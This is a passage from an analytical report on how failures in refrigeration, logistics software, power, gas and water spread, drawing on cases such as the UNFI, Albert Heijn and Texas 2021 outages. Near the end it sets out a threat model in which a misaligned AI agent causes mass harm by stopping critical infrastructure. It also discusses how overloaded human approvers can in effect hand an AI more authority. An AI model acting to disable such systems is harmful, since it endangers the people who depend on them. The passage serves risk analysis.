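The International Institute of Refrigeration, an intergovernmental body, wants governments to recognise refrigeration as critical infrastructure for health and food security (*Countries urged to establish national refrigeration committees*, 2025). It estimates that 46 percent of the world's food, by weight, should be refrigerated but only 47 percent of that food is, according to the Cool Coalition's *The Role of Refrigeration in Worldwide nutrition* (2020). Roughly 22 percent of all food therefore both needs refrigeration and gets it.

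The same estimate puts losses from lack of refrigeration at 475 million tonnes, or 13 percent of production. UNEP and FAO's *Sustainable Food Cold Chains* gives 526 million tonnes for 2017, or 12 percent, and says this could feed about a billion people. That number of people looks too high. Each person would get 1.4 kilograms of food a day, which would supply about 900 kilocalories if it were all milk, less than half of what an adult needs. Most fruit and vegetables supply even less energy per kilogram.

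Measuring food by weight also exaggerates how much people depend on refrigeration for survival. Wheat, rice, maize, dried beans, cooking oil and tinned food need no cooling, and they could supply enough energy if mills, transport and cooking still worked. Without refrigeration, diets would be poorer and much more food would spoil, but losing synthetic nitrogen fertilizer would threaten more lives because it would shrink the grain harvest.

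Cities are especially exposed to a loss of refrigeration. Their milk, meat and fresh vegetables come from distant farms through refrigerated depots, and shops could not replace them with dry food overnight. Before mechanical refrigeration, cities relied on nearby dairies, natural ice and salted meat. Few cities could now rebuild those arrangements within weeks.

For some medicines, the claim holds more directly. People with type 1 diabetes usually die within days or weeks without insulin. Their own refrigerator matters less than the cold chain behind it, because insulin can survive at room temperature long enough to use but not long enough to sit in warehouses for its normal shelf life of two years or so. If a patient has S days' supply at home and insulin keeps for L days without cooling, the buffer is the smaller of the two:

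B = min(S, L)

For a patient with 90 days' supply of insulin, B is 28 days by the FDA's limit. By Cochrane's figures for unopened human insulin, B is about 60 days at 37 °C and the full 90 days at 25 °C. For a patient with one week's supply, B is seven days under any of these limits, so an extra vial would help more than a better refrigerator.

People who use refrigerated medicines and have little in reserve are exposed first, especially in hot places. They include people on insulin, children taking liquid antibiotics mixed by a pharmacist, and patients who keep biological medicines at home. Cochrane's *Human insulin less temperature-sensitive than previously thought* notes that millions of people with diabetes in poorer countries already have no refrigeration. Some use clay pots, which cool by evaporation. In the one clinical study Cochrane found, such pots stayed at 25 to 27 °C while the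 outside air reached 34 to 43 °C.

Poor households have the hardest time replacing spoiled food. A family that spends its monthly benefit on filling a freezer can lose most of a month's food in two days without power. After storms cut power to more than 100,000 homes around Cincinnati in August 2026, *Power outage food safety* (Nimmo, 2026) explained how people on SNAP, the main US food aid programme, could get help with the cost of spoiled food.

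## Logistics, the systems that decide where goods go

In large supermarket chains, computers now make most of the decisions about how much food each shop gets and when. If these computers stop, food can sit in a working warehouse while shelves a few kilometres away are empty.

### From a shelf back to the port

When a customer buys a bag of imported rice, the till subtracts one bag from the shop's stock record. Reordering software compares the record with a target level and orders the difference. A common rule for the target is

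T = d × n + z × s × √n

where d is average daily sales, n is the number of days each order has to cover, s is the typical day-to-day variation in sales and z sets the safety margin. Suppose a shop sells 20 bags a day, give or take 6. It orders every day and a delivery takes two days, so n = 3. With z = 2, the target is about 81 bags. If the shop has 35 bags and another 20 are on their way, the software orders 26.

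The software orders the right amount only if its stock record is correct. If thieves have taken the 35 bags on record, the software still orders 26, although the shop needs 61. If the tills stop reporting sales, the record stays at its last level and the software soon stops ordering.

The order goes to a distribution centre, where warehouse software tracks the location of every pallet and gives workers a list of what to pick. Routing software then assigns the goods to lorries and puts the stops in order. Twelve stops can be arranged in about 479 million ways, so the software looks for a good route without trying them all. A dispatcher with a map can find a workable route for one lorry, but planning routes for hundreds of lorries by hand every night takes many people and wastes fuel.

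Imported rice comes through a port in one of thousands of near-identical containers. The terminal's software records where each container is and plans the crane moves. The importer sends customs an electronic declaration, and the terminal normally keeps the container until customs releases it. Businesses along the chain usually pay each other weeks after delivery, so if payment systems fail they can keep shipping on trust for a while, but a shop whose card terminals fail has to take cash or turn customers away.

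| Step | Physical capacity | Information that directs it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Shelves, staff | Sales and stock records | Count the shelves |
| Reordering | None | Forecasts, target levels | Phone in an order, or repeat last week's |
| Warehouse | Pallets, forklifts | Location of each pallet | Search with paper lists |
| Transport | Lorries, drivers, fuel | Loads and routes | Fixed routes |
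| Port | Cranes, yard space | Position and destination of each container | Paper lists and slow searches |
| Customs | Officers, inspection bays | Declarations, releases | Paper forms, or release first and check later |
| Payment | Cash | Card approvals, invoices | Cash and credit |

When information systems fail, supply can stop even though all the physical capacity is intact. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down a major US fuel pipeline for about five days after an attack on its business computers, though the pipe was undamaged. In the formula for unmet need, a stock therefore counts towards the buffer B only if someone can direct it to the people who need it. When a distribution centre loses its software, B shrinks to what is already in the shops.

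### How many days of stock there are

Shops hold the smallest reserves of fresh food. When the systems of the Dutch supermarket chain Albert Heijn went down in October 2026, gaps appeared among the fruit and vegetables on the first day, though the shops still had food to sell three days later. Daan Heijnk, editor of the Dutch trade publication Distrifood, therefore overstated the problem in saying that the chain's shops hold no stock and get everything on the day, as reported in The Brussels Times' *'A louse in a house'* (2026).

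US Census Bureau ratios of stock to sales imply that American food shops hold, on average, goods worth roughly three weeks of sales, and grocery wholesalers about the same. These averages include both yoghurt that sells within days and spices that stay on the shelf for months. For oil, the International Energy Agency requires member countries that are net importers to hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A country that produces half the oil it uses could meet this rule with enough stock for 45 days of normal demand.

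| Stock | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh produce in Albert Heijn shops | About 1 | First gaps after deliveries stopped |
| All goods in US food shops | About 20 | Census Bureau ratio |
| US grocery wholesalers | About 20 | Census Bureau ratio |
| Hospital supplies | 4 | The Joint Commission's planning period, not a count of stock |
| Water treatment chemicals | Up to 30 | Storage space in *Recommended Standards for Water Works* |
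| National oil stocks | 90 days of net imports | International Energy Agency minimum |

The oil figure is a poor guide to local shortages because most of that oil is in large depots or still at refineries, while filling stations commonly need a delivery every few days.

### Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017, malware spread through Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including Maersk, the largest container shipping line. To contain the damage, Maersk shut down systems at its shipping line, port terminals and freight business, Damco (iTnews, *Maersk's NotPetya losses could hit $378 million*, 2017). The next day, the shipping line could not take new orders, and some of Maersk's 76 port terminals were congested (Fortune, *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks*, 2017).

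Recovery took twelve days, until 9 July. Insurance Journal reported that the attack reduced business volumes for a couple of weeks and cost the company an estimated $200 million to $300 million.

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that volume had dropped by only about 20 percent while the company rebuilt its computers, because staff handled the rest by hand. His figure puts the manual fallback m at about 0.8. He had reason to praise his staff, but a much larger drop would probably have cost Maersk more than it reported. Ships take weeks to cross an ocean, which gave people on land time to work out where the containers should go.

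### UNFI, June 2025

United Natural Foods Inc. (UNFI) is a large US grocery wholesaler and the main supplier of Whole Foods Market. It noticed unusual activity on 5 June 2025 and had shut down its whole network by the evening of 6 June. Ordering, picking and shipping stopped, according to Claims Journal (2025). Managers could not phone the warehouse workers to tell them to stay home. Two days later, some forklift drivers came back and prepared shipments with pen and paper.

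A manager at a group of co-operative food shops told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that "the trucks kind of just stopped coming." At a Whole Foods in Manhattan, the shelves for ice cream, white bread and yoghurt were empty. Grocery Dive reported that pharmacies in UNFI's own Cub supermarkets had trouble filling prescriptions for about a week.

UNFI (2025) said most of its distribution centres were shipping again by 13 June, partly with manual workarounds, and announced on 26 June that it had restored its core systems. Retailers told Food Trade News that normal service had returned on 23 June, 17 days after the shutdown (*Bad Times At UNFI*, 2025). Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2025) reported that some shelves in Eugene, Oregon, were still empty two and a half weeks after the attack.

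UNFI's lost sales allow a rough estimate of how much the workarounds achieved. The company expected to lose $350 million to $400 million in sales, as DeLuca (2025) reported in *UNFI Sustains Up To $75M Loss From Cybersecurity Incident*. It normally sells about $85 million a day, so it lost between four and five days' sales. Over the 17 days, m therefore averaged about 0.75, though it was close to zero in the first days. The workarounds, spoiled food and more expensive purchases together added about $20 million to operating costs.

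### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed its customers' Windows computers by sending them an update with a defective file. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines (Humphreys and Tang, 2024, *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*).

The effects were much larger than that share suggests, because CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations that many others rely on. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* describes how airlines cancelled flights, some emergency call centres could not function and hospitals could not keep appointments. *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), by the US government's auditor, GAO, also reports interruptions to critical hospital care. Ports were also hit, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024).

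CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but staff often had to repair each computer separately, and some computers needed as many as 15 restarts. The company's chief executive said that more than 97 percent of its Windows users were back online by 25 July. R was therefore a few hours for some firms and most of a week for others. Staff used familiar workarounds, such as handwritten boarding passes and paper patient notes.

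### Albert Heijn, October 2026

Ahold Delhaize, a larger group than UNFI, went through a similar shutdown on 11 October 2026, when it took systems offline after finding signs of an intrusion. It owns Albert Heijn, the biggest Dutch supermarket chain, and several large American chains. According to Ahold Delhaize (2026), the shutdown affected most of its brands in Europe and the United States, but all stores stayed open.

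Work stopped completely on Monday at some of Albert Heijn's six Dutch distribution centres, Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Albert Heijn begins restocking as hack traced to foreign servers*. The centres had plenty of stock but no way to tell which shop needed what. Staff sent out goods anyway, more or less at random, and Heijnk described shops with full shelves of bananas and no other fruit or vegetables. Electronic shelf labels also showed expired offers, according to Martin (2026) in *Cyber incident hits grocery stores in US, Netherlands and Belgium*.

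Restocking began on Tuesday, but on Wednesday some shelves were emptier than the day before. "We get small amounts in and don't know beforehand what," a shop worker in Utrecht said in Dagblad010's *Schappen bij diverse Albert Heijns steeds leger na cyberincident* (2026). By Thursday the centres were running again, though fruit, vegetables and dairy were still short in several cities, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nog altijd lege schappen bij Albert Heijn, maar leveringen komen op gang* (2026).

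Online orders took longer to restore. They were down for eleven days, according to trend.at's *Hacker-Angriff kostet Ahold Millionen* (2026), and resumed on 23 October, according to Best's *Albert Heijn resumes online deliveries after cyber outage* (2026). Most shoppers could walk to a shop instead, but people who cannot leave home could not. Martin found a housebound customer of the group's American chain Stop & Shop who was worried about a delivery due that Thursday.

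Ahold Delhaize expects to lose €200 million to €250 million in sales because of the cyberattack, as Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales*. That is about one normal day's sales for the whole group. Albert Heijn's Belgian shops did better than its Dutch ones because they could switch to another supply system and draw on other distribution centres.

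Maersk, UNFI and Ahold Delhaize all switched off systems themselves to stop an intruder from getting further. This precaution therefore caused much of the outage, and R included the time staff needed to check that each system was safe to restart. A company that had to switch off a suspect AI agent could face a similar outage.

### Whether cities are nine meals from disorder

The American journalist Alfred Henry Lewis wrote in 1906 that only nine meals, or three days of food, stood between mankind and anarchy. UNFI's disruption lasted 17 days and Albert Heijn's shops had gaps for at least four, yet customers mostly bought something else or shopped elsewhere. Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn start systemen weer op, concurrenten merken extra drukte* (2026) reports that the food security minister, Silvio Erkens, told parliament that other Dutch chains were busier than usual but got their normal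 supplies.

These cases count against the idea that empty shelves alone cause disorder, but they hardly test the saying itself, because nobody in them had to miss nine meals.

The shortages of 2020 had a different cause, a sudden rise in demand. If deliveries stay at the normal rate and customers buy k times as much as usual, enough stock for B days of normal sales lasts B / (k − 1) days. British grocery sales rose by about a fifth in the four weeks to 22 March 2020, according to the market research company Kantar. At that rate, three days' stock would last 15 days. If pasta sales tripled, three days' stock of pasta would last a day and a half. Shops limited how much each customer could buy, suppliers made fewer varieties in larger amounts, and most shelves filled up again within weeks.

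Goods were also in the wrong place that spring. American dairy farmers poured milk away while some shops rationed it, because plants that packed milk for schools and restaurants could not quickly switch to household cartons. Better information alone would not have got the milk to shops, because the plants lacked the right packing equipment.

Hunger protests in 2020, such as those in Santiago, Chile, in May, came mainly from people who had lost their income because of the lockdown, while shops still had food. Disorder therefore seems to depend at least as much on who can afford food, and whether people expect help, as on how much food is in the shops. Nobody knows how people in a large city would behave after a week with almost no deliveries. In October, the Dutch government was finishing an emergency food plan for scenarios that Erkens called far more disruptive than Albert Heijn's.

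### Which substitutes worked, and what they depended on

Paper orders worked because warehouse staff knew their products and still had the lorries and forklifts to move them. A chain that had replaced most of its pickers and drivers with robots and driverless lorries would have fewer people to carry out paper orders.

During UNFI's shutdown, rival suppliers were most useful to shops that already had accounts with them. Mariposa Market in California, which had used several distributors for years, was barely affected, according to The Mendocino Voice. A Pennsylvania supermarket found a new wholesaler through a trade association and stayed almost fully stocked, Grocery Dive reported. Its co-owner warned that a shop usually can't get all its groceries, dairy and frozen food from a wholesaler it hasn't dealt with before. A small Wisconsin shop that got two thirds of its goods from UNFI found another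 wholesaler, but with far fewer organic products. A Connecticut grocer's contract allowed it to buy elsewhere only what its main distributor did not sell.

Rivals also need spare capacity. If suppliers with a share q of the market stop, the others have to increase their sales by a fraction q / (1 − q) to replace them. Albert Heijn has about 37 percent of the Dutch grocery market, so if it had stopped completely, its rivals would have had to sell 59 percent more. If Jumbo, with about a fifth of the market, had used the same software and stopped too, the remaining chains would have had to sell 2.3 times their normal amount. Few could find the lorries and staff for that in a week, even with full warehouses.

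A single attack can already cause competing companies to lose goods at the same time. On the weekend of Albert Heijn's shutdown, a separate attack disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets, and rival chains had to throw away fresh and frozen food. Ahold Delhaize said there was no evidence of a link between the two incidents.

In the CrowdStrike outage, otherwise unrelated firms failed within hours of one another because they had installed the same software update. Humphreys and Tang note that disruption can spread more widely when few providers supply a component. The Congressional Research Service adds that the outage did not hit every company in an industry, so customers often had an alternative. If most wholesalers relied on one AI model for ordering and routing, and that model failed, their customers might not have one.

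A shared model could also cause a shortage while running normally. Ordering two weeks' extra stock when a rice shipment is late is sensible for one chain, but if every chain's AI agent does it on the same morning, the wholesalers run out and the agents may order even more. Different forecasting methods would spread the orders over several days. A mistake in a cloud model would be easier to reverse than the CrowdStrike update was, because the provider can restore the previous version for every customer at once, without sending anyone to each computer. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and wrong orders are hard to spot until the lorry arrives.

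## How the loss of one system spreads to the others

The length of an outage in one system, R, often depends on whether the other systems are working, although the formula for unmet need treats R as a fixed number. A crew repairing a power line needs fuel for its truck and a working phone, and supplying either takes electricity.

### Loops between systems

Gas-fired power stations and the gas industry depend on each other. The industry uses a lot of electricity to extract gas, separate it from oil and water, inject antifreeze and move the gas along pipelines, according to *The Texas Power Crisis Didn't Have to Happen*, from the engineering society ASME. Power and communications also depend on each other, and CISA's *Infrastructure Dependency Primer* notes that water systems rely on communications too. The table lists the main loops, with rough times.

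| Loop | What each needs from the other | What delays the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power and gas | Fuel for power stations; electricity for wells, processing and compressors | Gas already in the pipelines, for hours to a day or so |
| Power and telecoms | Contact with power stations and repair crews; electricity for masts and exchanges | Batteries, for less than an hour at most British masts |
| Power and water | Cooling and steam; electricity for pumps | Water towers, for half a day to two days |
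| Power, chlorine and water | Chlorine makers need power, waterworks need chlorine, many power stations need water | Chemical stocks, for weeks |
| Power and transport | Spare parts, crews and diesel; electricity for fuel pumps and refineries | Fuel in tanks, for days |

Transport also carries the chlorine to the waterworks and the diesel to everyone's backup generators, so it affects every row.

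The length of an outage mostly determines which loops matter. The Iberian blackout lasted long enough to cut off telephones that people needed for the restart, but it ended well before chlorine stocks could run out. In *Critical infrastructure is increasingly exposed to climate hazards*, Anvari, Juhola and colleagues expect electrification to strengthen these interdependencies. A house with an electric heater and an electric car has fewer ways to manage without the grid.

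### Texas in February 2021

A long freeze in Texas set off several of these loops at once. On the evening of 14 February 2021, demand for electricity reached a winter record of 69,871 MW while power stations were failing in the cold. Soon after midnight the grid's frequency began to fall, and at 1:20 a.m. the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered the first power cuts to customers. At one point its staff had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generators from disconnecting automatically, a loss that could have blacked out the whole grid.

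They succeeded, but the cuts went on for nearly three days. Texas could import only just over 1,000 MW from its neighbours, while MISO, a grid operator to the east, imported nearly 13,000 MW at its peak and had to cut customers off only for hours. ERCOT had planned to rotate the cuts, but the local companies had to spare hospitals and other critical users and keep at least a quarter of demand available for automatic load shedding. That left too few circuits to rotate, and some people had no power for as long as four days.

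The power and gas figures below come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards. The number of customers comes from *Cascading risks* (Busby, Baker and colleagues, 2021). The water figures come from The Texas Tribune's *Texans now face a water crisis after enduring days without power* (2021) and from *Tracking the Post-Disaster Evolution of Water Infrastructure Resilience* (Tiedmann, Spearing and colleagues, 2023). Svitek (2022) reported the official death toll, and BuzzFeed News (2021) made the other estimate.

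| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Generating capacity out of service, 15–17 February | 34,000 MW on average |
| Largest cut to customers | 20,000 MW |
| Customers without power at the peak | More than 4.5 million, or over 10 million people |
| Texas gas production at its lowest | 70.1 percent below January's average |
| Water systems disrupted | More than 1,180, affecting 14.6 million people |
| Texans who lost running water | About 49 percent, for over two days on average |
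| Official deaths | 246 |
| Estimated extra deaths, week ending 20 February | 702 (range 426 to 978) |

Most of the gas facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not on the lists of customers whose power should stay on, so cuts meant to save the grid also stopped some of the wells and processing plants that supplied its fuel. Rice Magazine's *The Explainer* describes a spiral in which compressors lost power, gas power stations produced less electricity, and more compressors stopped. The lists did not show that the grid depended on these facilities, so an AI agent working from them would have cut off the same ones.

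The main cause was the cold, which hit the gas and power systems directly, and the loop between them made things worse. FERC and NERC attribute 58 percent of the fall in gas production to freezing and other weather effects, and between 21.5 and 23.5 percent to loss of power. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 percent had failed or reduced output before ERCOT cut off any customers. On 17 February, the worst day for gas, loss of power accounted for 21.6 percent of the decline across the region. If the share was the same in Texas, production there would still have fallen by about 55 percent with power at every well and compressor. Frozen equipment at power stations caused more generator outages than the gas shortage did.

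The water supply also failed for several reasons. Of the 20 large utilities that Tiedmann and colleagues studied, 85 percent lost power at treatment or pumping sites. Many had some backup power, but diesel ran low or turned to gel in the cold. Burst pipes drained the system, and millions of people left their taps dripping to keep their pipes from freezing. False rumours that utilities were about to turn off the water led people to fill containers, which lowered the pressure further. When the city of Denton lost its gas supply, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations, so the gas shortage also affected the water supply. PBS (2021) reported that a patient in Abilene died because the water pressure was too low for medical treatment.

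The two death figures differ because they count different things. The official count of 246, close to two thirds of them from hypothermia, relies on death certificates and reports, which can miss a person whose heart failed in a freezing house. BuzzFeed News compared all deaths except those from Covid-19 with the number expected from earlier years, and found that cardiovascular deaths had jumped. The higher estimate is probably nearer the truth. BuzzFeed News also found, according to the public radio station HPPR, that neighbouring states with the same storm but no widespread outages had no such spike, which suggests that many of the people who died would have survived the cold if they had kept power. Per head of population, the estimate is about seven times the excess deaths that Konstantinoudis and Riou found in Spain after the 2025 blackout.

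### The inoperability model

Engineers have a standard way to calculate how a loss spreads. Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang introduced it in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001), adapting Wassily Leontief's tables of what industries buy from one another. Joost Santos and Haimes gave it its usual economic form in *Modeling the Demand Reduction Input-Output (I-O) Inoperability Due to Terrorism of Interconnected Infrastructures* (2004). The model is

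q = A\*q + c\*, which gives q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*

Here q lists each sector's inoperability, which is the share of its planned output that it fails to produce, from 0 (normal) to 1 (stopped). Similarly, c\* lists the losses caused by outside events, such as a freeze. Each entry a\*ᵢⱼ of the matrix A\* is the loss that sector i suffers per unit of inoperability in sector j. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

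Take two sectors, power (P) and gas (G), with invented numbers. Power loses 0.4 of its output for each unit of gas lost, and gas loses 0.2 for each unit of power lost. A freeze then removes 30 percent of gas production:

q_P = 0.4 q_G

q_G = 0.2 q_P + 0.3

Substituting the first equation into the second gives q_G = 0.08 q_G + 0.3, so q_G = 0.3 / 0.92 = 0.326 and q_P = 0.130. Inverting the matrix solves the same kind of equations for any number of sectors.

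*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) writes the model as repeated rounds of losses. Gas first loses 0.3 of its output, so power loses 0.12. That reduces gas by another 0.024, which reduces power by another 0.0096, and so on until the changes are negligible. The loop multiplies the original gas loss by 1 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.2), or about 1.09. With stronger links of 0.9 and 0.8, it would multiply the loss by about 3.6, and the model would show gas losing 107 percent of its output.

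The model produces that impossible answer because it treats every effect as proportional, while real systems have thresholds. In Texas, a few more minutes at low frequency could have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generators at once, which no fixed coefficient can describe. The model has no stocks, so a town loses water at the same moment as power, even if its tower holds two days' supply. It also leaves out adaptation, such as switching fuels or buying elsewhere. General equilibrium models can include substitution and non-proportional effects, as *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) notes, but they need many more assumptions.

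Another problem with using the 2004 version to study survival is that it calculates A\* from sales data and follows lost orders from customers back to suppliers. For example, a closed factory buys less electricity. But people's lives depend on links from suppliers to customers, such as from the power station to the waterworks. The equation still works if someone measures those physical links, but few such measurements exist.

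The model is more useful for comparing plans than for predicting totals. Jiang and Haimes (2004), in *Risk Management for Leontief‐Based Interdependent Systems*, show that choosing where the first loss falls can greatly reduce the losses that follow. Texas made that kind of choice after the freeze, with a June 2021 law that required officials to map the electricity supply chain and write rules for designating gas facilities as critical customers.

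### Why a cheap input can matter so much

Estimates of the cost of the Texas outages differ by a factor of about 20 to 30. Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, obtained a mean loss of $4.18 billion from several input-output models. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put direct and indirect losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. The gap is partly due to damage such as burst pipes, which models of lost output don't include.

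Another part is the price analysts put on electricity. In one of their methods, Sprintson and Oughton value an hour of lost utility service at 18 cents per person. The Dallas analysts separately value power lost by households at $117.60 per megawatt-hour, or about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is roughly what Texans normally pay, and far less than someone in a freezing house would have paid.

Economists have a theorem that seems to justify using normal prices. Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that in an efficient economy, a small change in an industry's productivity Aᵢ changes total output Y by

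Δ ln Y ≈ λᵢ × Δ ln Aᵢ

where λᵢ is the industry's sales divided by GDP. If its sales equal 2 percent of GDP, a 1 percent fall in its productivity costs about 0.02 percent of GDP, however many other industries use its product. The price already reflects what one more unit is worth to them.

The theorem holds only for small changes. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi added the next term, which depends on how λᵢ changes. When users can't easily replace an input, its price soars as it becomes scarce, so its share of spending rises and each further unit lost does more damage. By their estimate, this roughly tripled the effect of the oil shocks of the 1970s. They point out that the simple theorem makes electricity and the retailer Walmart equally important because their sales are similar. A large loss of electricity would do more damage,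 because shoppers can go to another store but electric pumps can't run without power.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily users replace one input with others. At σ = 1 replacement is fairly easy, and at σ = 0 production follows a fixed recipe. If the input normally takes a share s of spending and a fraction g of it remains, a common model gives output, relative to normal, as

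Y = [(1 − s) + s × g^(1 − 1/σ)]^(1 / (1 − 1/σ))

The table uses s = 1 percent.

| Cut in the input | Output lost, σ = 1 | Output lost, σ = 0.1 | Output lost, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.01 percent | 1 percent |
| 30 percent | 0.4 percent | 2.3 percent | 30 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.9 percent | 33 percent | 60 percent |

For a tiny cut, the first two columns agree and Hulten's rule works. A 60 percent cut in the same input could reduce the economy's output by less than 1 percent or wipe out most of it, and you can't tell which from the input's price before the cut. σ usually rises over time as people find replacements, so the economy may be able to absorb over a year a loss that would be ruinous in a week.

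### The dispute over Russian gas

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Germany got more than half of its imported gas from Russia. After the invasion, German politicians argued over whether to stop buying it. Rüdiger Bachmann, David Baqaee and colleagues estimated in *What if?* (2022) that a sudden end to Russian energy imports would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP. The middle column of the table shows why a 30 percent gas shortage leads to a loss in that range even when gas is hard to replace.

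Critics thought gas was close to impossible to replace in the short run. The chemical industry uses it as a raw material as well as a fuel, and most other industries use chemicals, so they expected the shortage to spread down the supply chain. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, warned that an embargo on Russian gas could destroy the German economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on economic models of an embargo. The economist Tom Krebs estimated losses of about 3 to 8 percent of GDP from lost production alone.

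Germany did not impose the embargo, but Russia cut deliveries in steps from June and stopped the main pipeline by the start of September. In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann found that Germany reduced its gas use by about 20 percent and had only a mild recession. It bought gas from other countries, and firms switched fuels or made up for some of the missing gas by importing products that take a lot of gas to make, such as ammonia. Output fell sharply in the industries that use the most energy, but the loss did not spread through the rest of manufacturing as the critics had feared.

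Moll and Schularick had also worked on the 2022 estimate, so they were judging their own forecast. Krebs and Isabella Weber later compared output with its earlier trend and described losses on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis. Germany was also helped by having months to fill its gas stores, a mild winter and enough money to outbid poorer countries. Pakistan could not get all the liquefied gas it wanted in 2022 and had power cuts. Even so, the predictions of collapse were wrong, because they were based on a fixed supply chain.

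Texas could not have adapted in this way in three days. Substitution takes time, and it takes a supplier somewhere else that still works.

### If a whole country or the whole world lost its infrastructure

A global failure would take away those other suppliers. Jessica Moersdorf, Morgan Rivers and colleagues estimated the effect of such a failure on farming in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2024). They modelled statistically how yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat vary around the world with the use of fertilizer, pesticides, machinery and other inputs, then removed the inputs that depend on industry. Estimated yields fell by 15 to 37 percent in the first year, depending on the crop, with farmers rationing their remaining stocks, and by 35 to 48 percent once those stocks were gone. Some heavily industrial farming regions lost up to 75 percent, while most African countries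 lost much less.

The model can't cleanly separate the effect of each input, because the places it compares differ in many other ways and farms that use a lot of fertilizer tend to use machinery and pesticides as well. It also doesn't account for farmers changing crops or city people going to work in the fields. There has been no worldwide loss of inputs to test it against.

If the world's harvest of about 3,000 million tonnes of cereals shrank by 48 percent and people ate all that remained, an equal share would be about half a kilogram of grain a day, or roughly 1,800 kilocalories. Most people might survive on that plus whatever other food was left, but the sharing would be far from equal without ships, lorries and working markets.

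In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (2024), Simon Blouin and colleagues examine how a very large loss of power would affect food on its way to consumers. Any such estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how much mills, warehouses and drivers could do by hand and how soon some power would come back. No modern country has lost its whole grid for months, so the only data for checking those assumptions come from shorter or smaller outages.

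A much more extreme claim, that up to 90 percent of Americans would die within a year of a national outage, goes back to a congressional hearing in July 2008. William Graham chaired the EMP Commission, which Congress had set up to study electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that could damage electrical equipment over a wide area. A congressman mentioned a novel in which 90 percent of the population dies. Graham answered that there was no experience of such a loss, but that the country could probably support about 30 million people, a tenth of its population, as a basically rural economy.

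The claim that American land could feed only 30 million people rests on a weak analogy with the nineteenth century. American farms now grow about 450 million tonnes of cereals a year. Even if the harvest fell by 75 percent, the worst regional figure in Moersdorf's study, it would still provide around 3,000 kilocalories per person per day. A great many people could still starve, but the cause would be the difficulty of transporting the grain, most of it meant for animals, to where people need it.

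The claim also depends on the outage covering the whole country for a year with little outside help. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, concluded in 2019 that a pulse could black out a region but would not bring down the national grid. Members of the commission disputed the institute's assumptions about the strength of the pulse.

Puerto Rico is the nearest real case. After Hurricane Maria in September 2017, some residents had no grid power for most of a year. BuzzFeed News estimated 961 extra deaths by late October, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 by the following February, or about 9 in every 10,000 people. Graham's figure is a thousand times higher. Puerto Rico had ships, aircraft and fuel from outside, which a country in a national outage might not get in time, so its death rate probably far understates the worst case. A year without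 power across the United States could plausibly kill millions, starting with people who depend on medicines, dialysis or pumped water, but there is no good basis for a more exact number.

Even 90 percent of Americans are less than 4 percent of the world's population. Human extinction would require every group of survivors to die out, including herders, fishing communities and farmers who use little or no bought fertilizer. These groups would lose trade and medicines, but their food does not depend on automated systems. In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez analyzed whether the collapse of civilization would lead directly to extinction. She considered cases in which well over 90 percent of people die, and judged extinction very unlikely in most of them. Her reasoning relies on survivors being numerous and spread out, and on the cause of the collapse not continuing to kill them.

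A misaligned agent might not meet that last condition. It could cause one of the worst disasters in history by stopping the machinery that people depend on. But to kill everyone, it would also have to find and attack people who had never relied on that machinery.

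## What AI systems already control in energy, water and industry

A misaligned agent would have the easiest access to this machinery if operators had already put the agent in charge of it. As of late 2026, most AI in power, water and chemical plants only gives advice, but some simpler learned systems already move valves and set chemical doses without a person approving each action.

Much of the evidence comes from vendors, sponsored articles and operators that want to export their technology. These sources can overstate or understate how much is automated. Companies that sell to factories tend to stress how little human work remains, while those that sell to cautious grid operators tend to stress that people stay in charge.

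### Four levels of control

The levels below describe what an AI system may do without a person, using the town water tank from the first section.

| Level | What the AI may do | At the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advise | Warns that the tank may run low tomorrow |
| 2 | Propose set points for a person to approve | Suggests refilling to 4.5 metres instead of 4, and waits |
| 3 | Change set points within fixed limits | Chooses any upper level from 3.5 to 4.5 metres |
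| 4 | Plan and act across several systems | Also buys electricity, orders chlorine and sends repair crews |

The level measures how much authority a system has, not how capable it is. A crude model at level 3 can do more damage than the best language model at level 1. Level 2 protects people only if someone checks the AI's proposals. An operator who has to approve hundreds of them in a shift may stop reading them, which in effect puts the AI at level 3.

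A narrow learned controller is a model trained to choose a few settings for one process, using data from that process or a simulator of it, and it can do nothing else. A general language model can use any tools its operator connects to it, so an AI agent built on one could in principle reach level 4. So far, operators have mostly given narrow controllers the authority to act and used language models for advice.

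### Narrow controllers that act without approval

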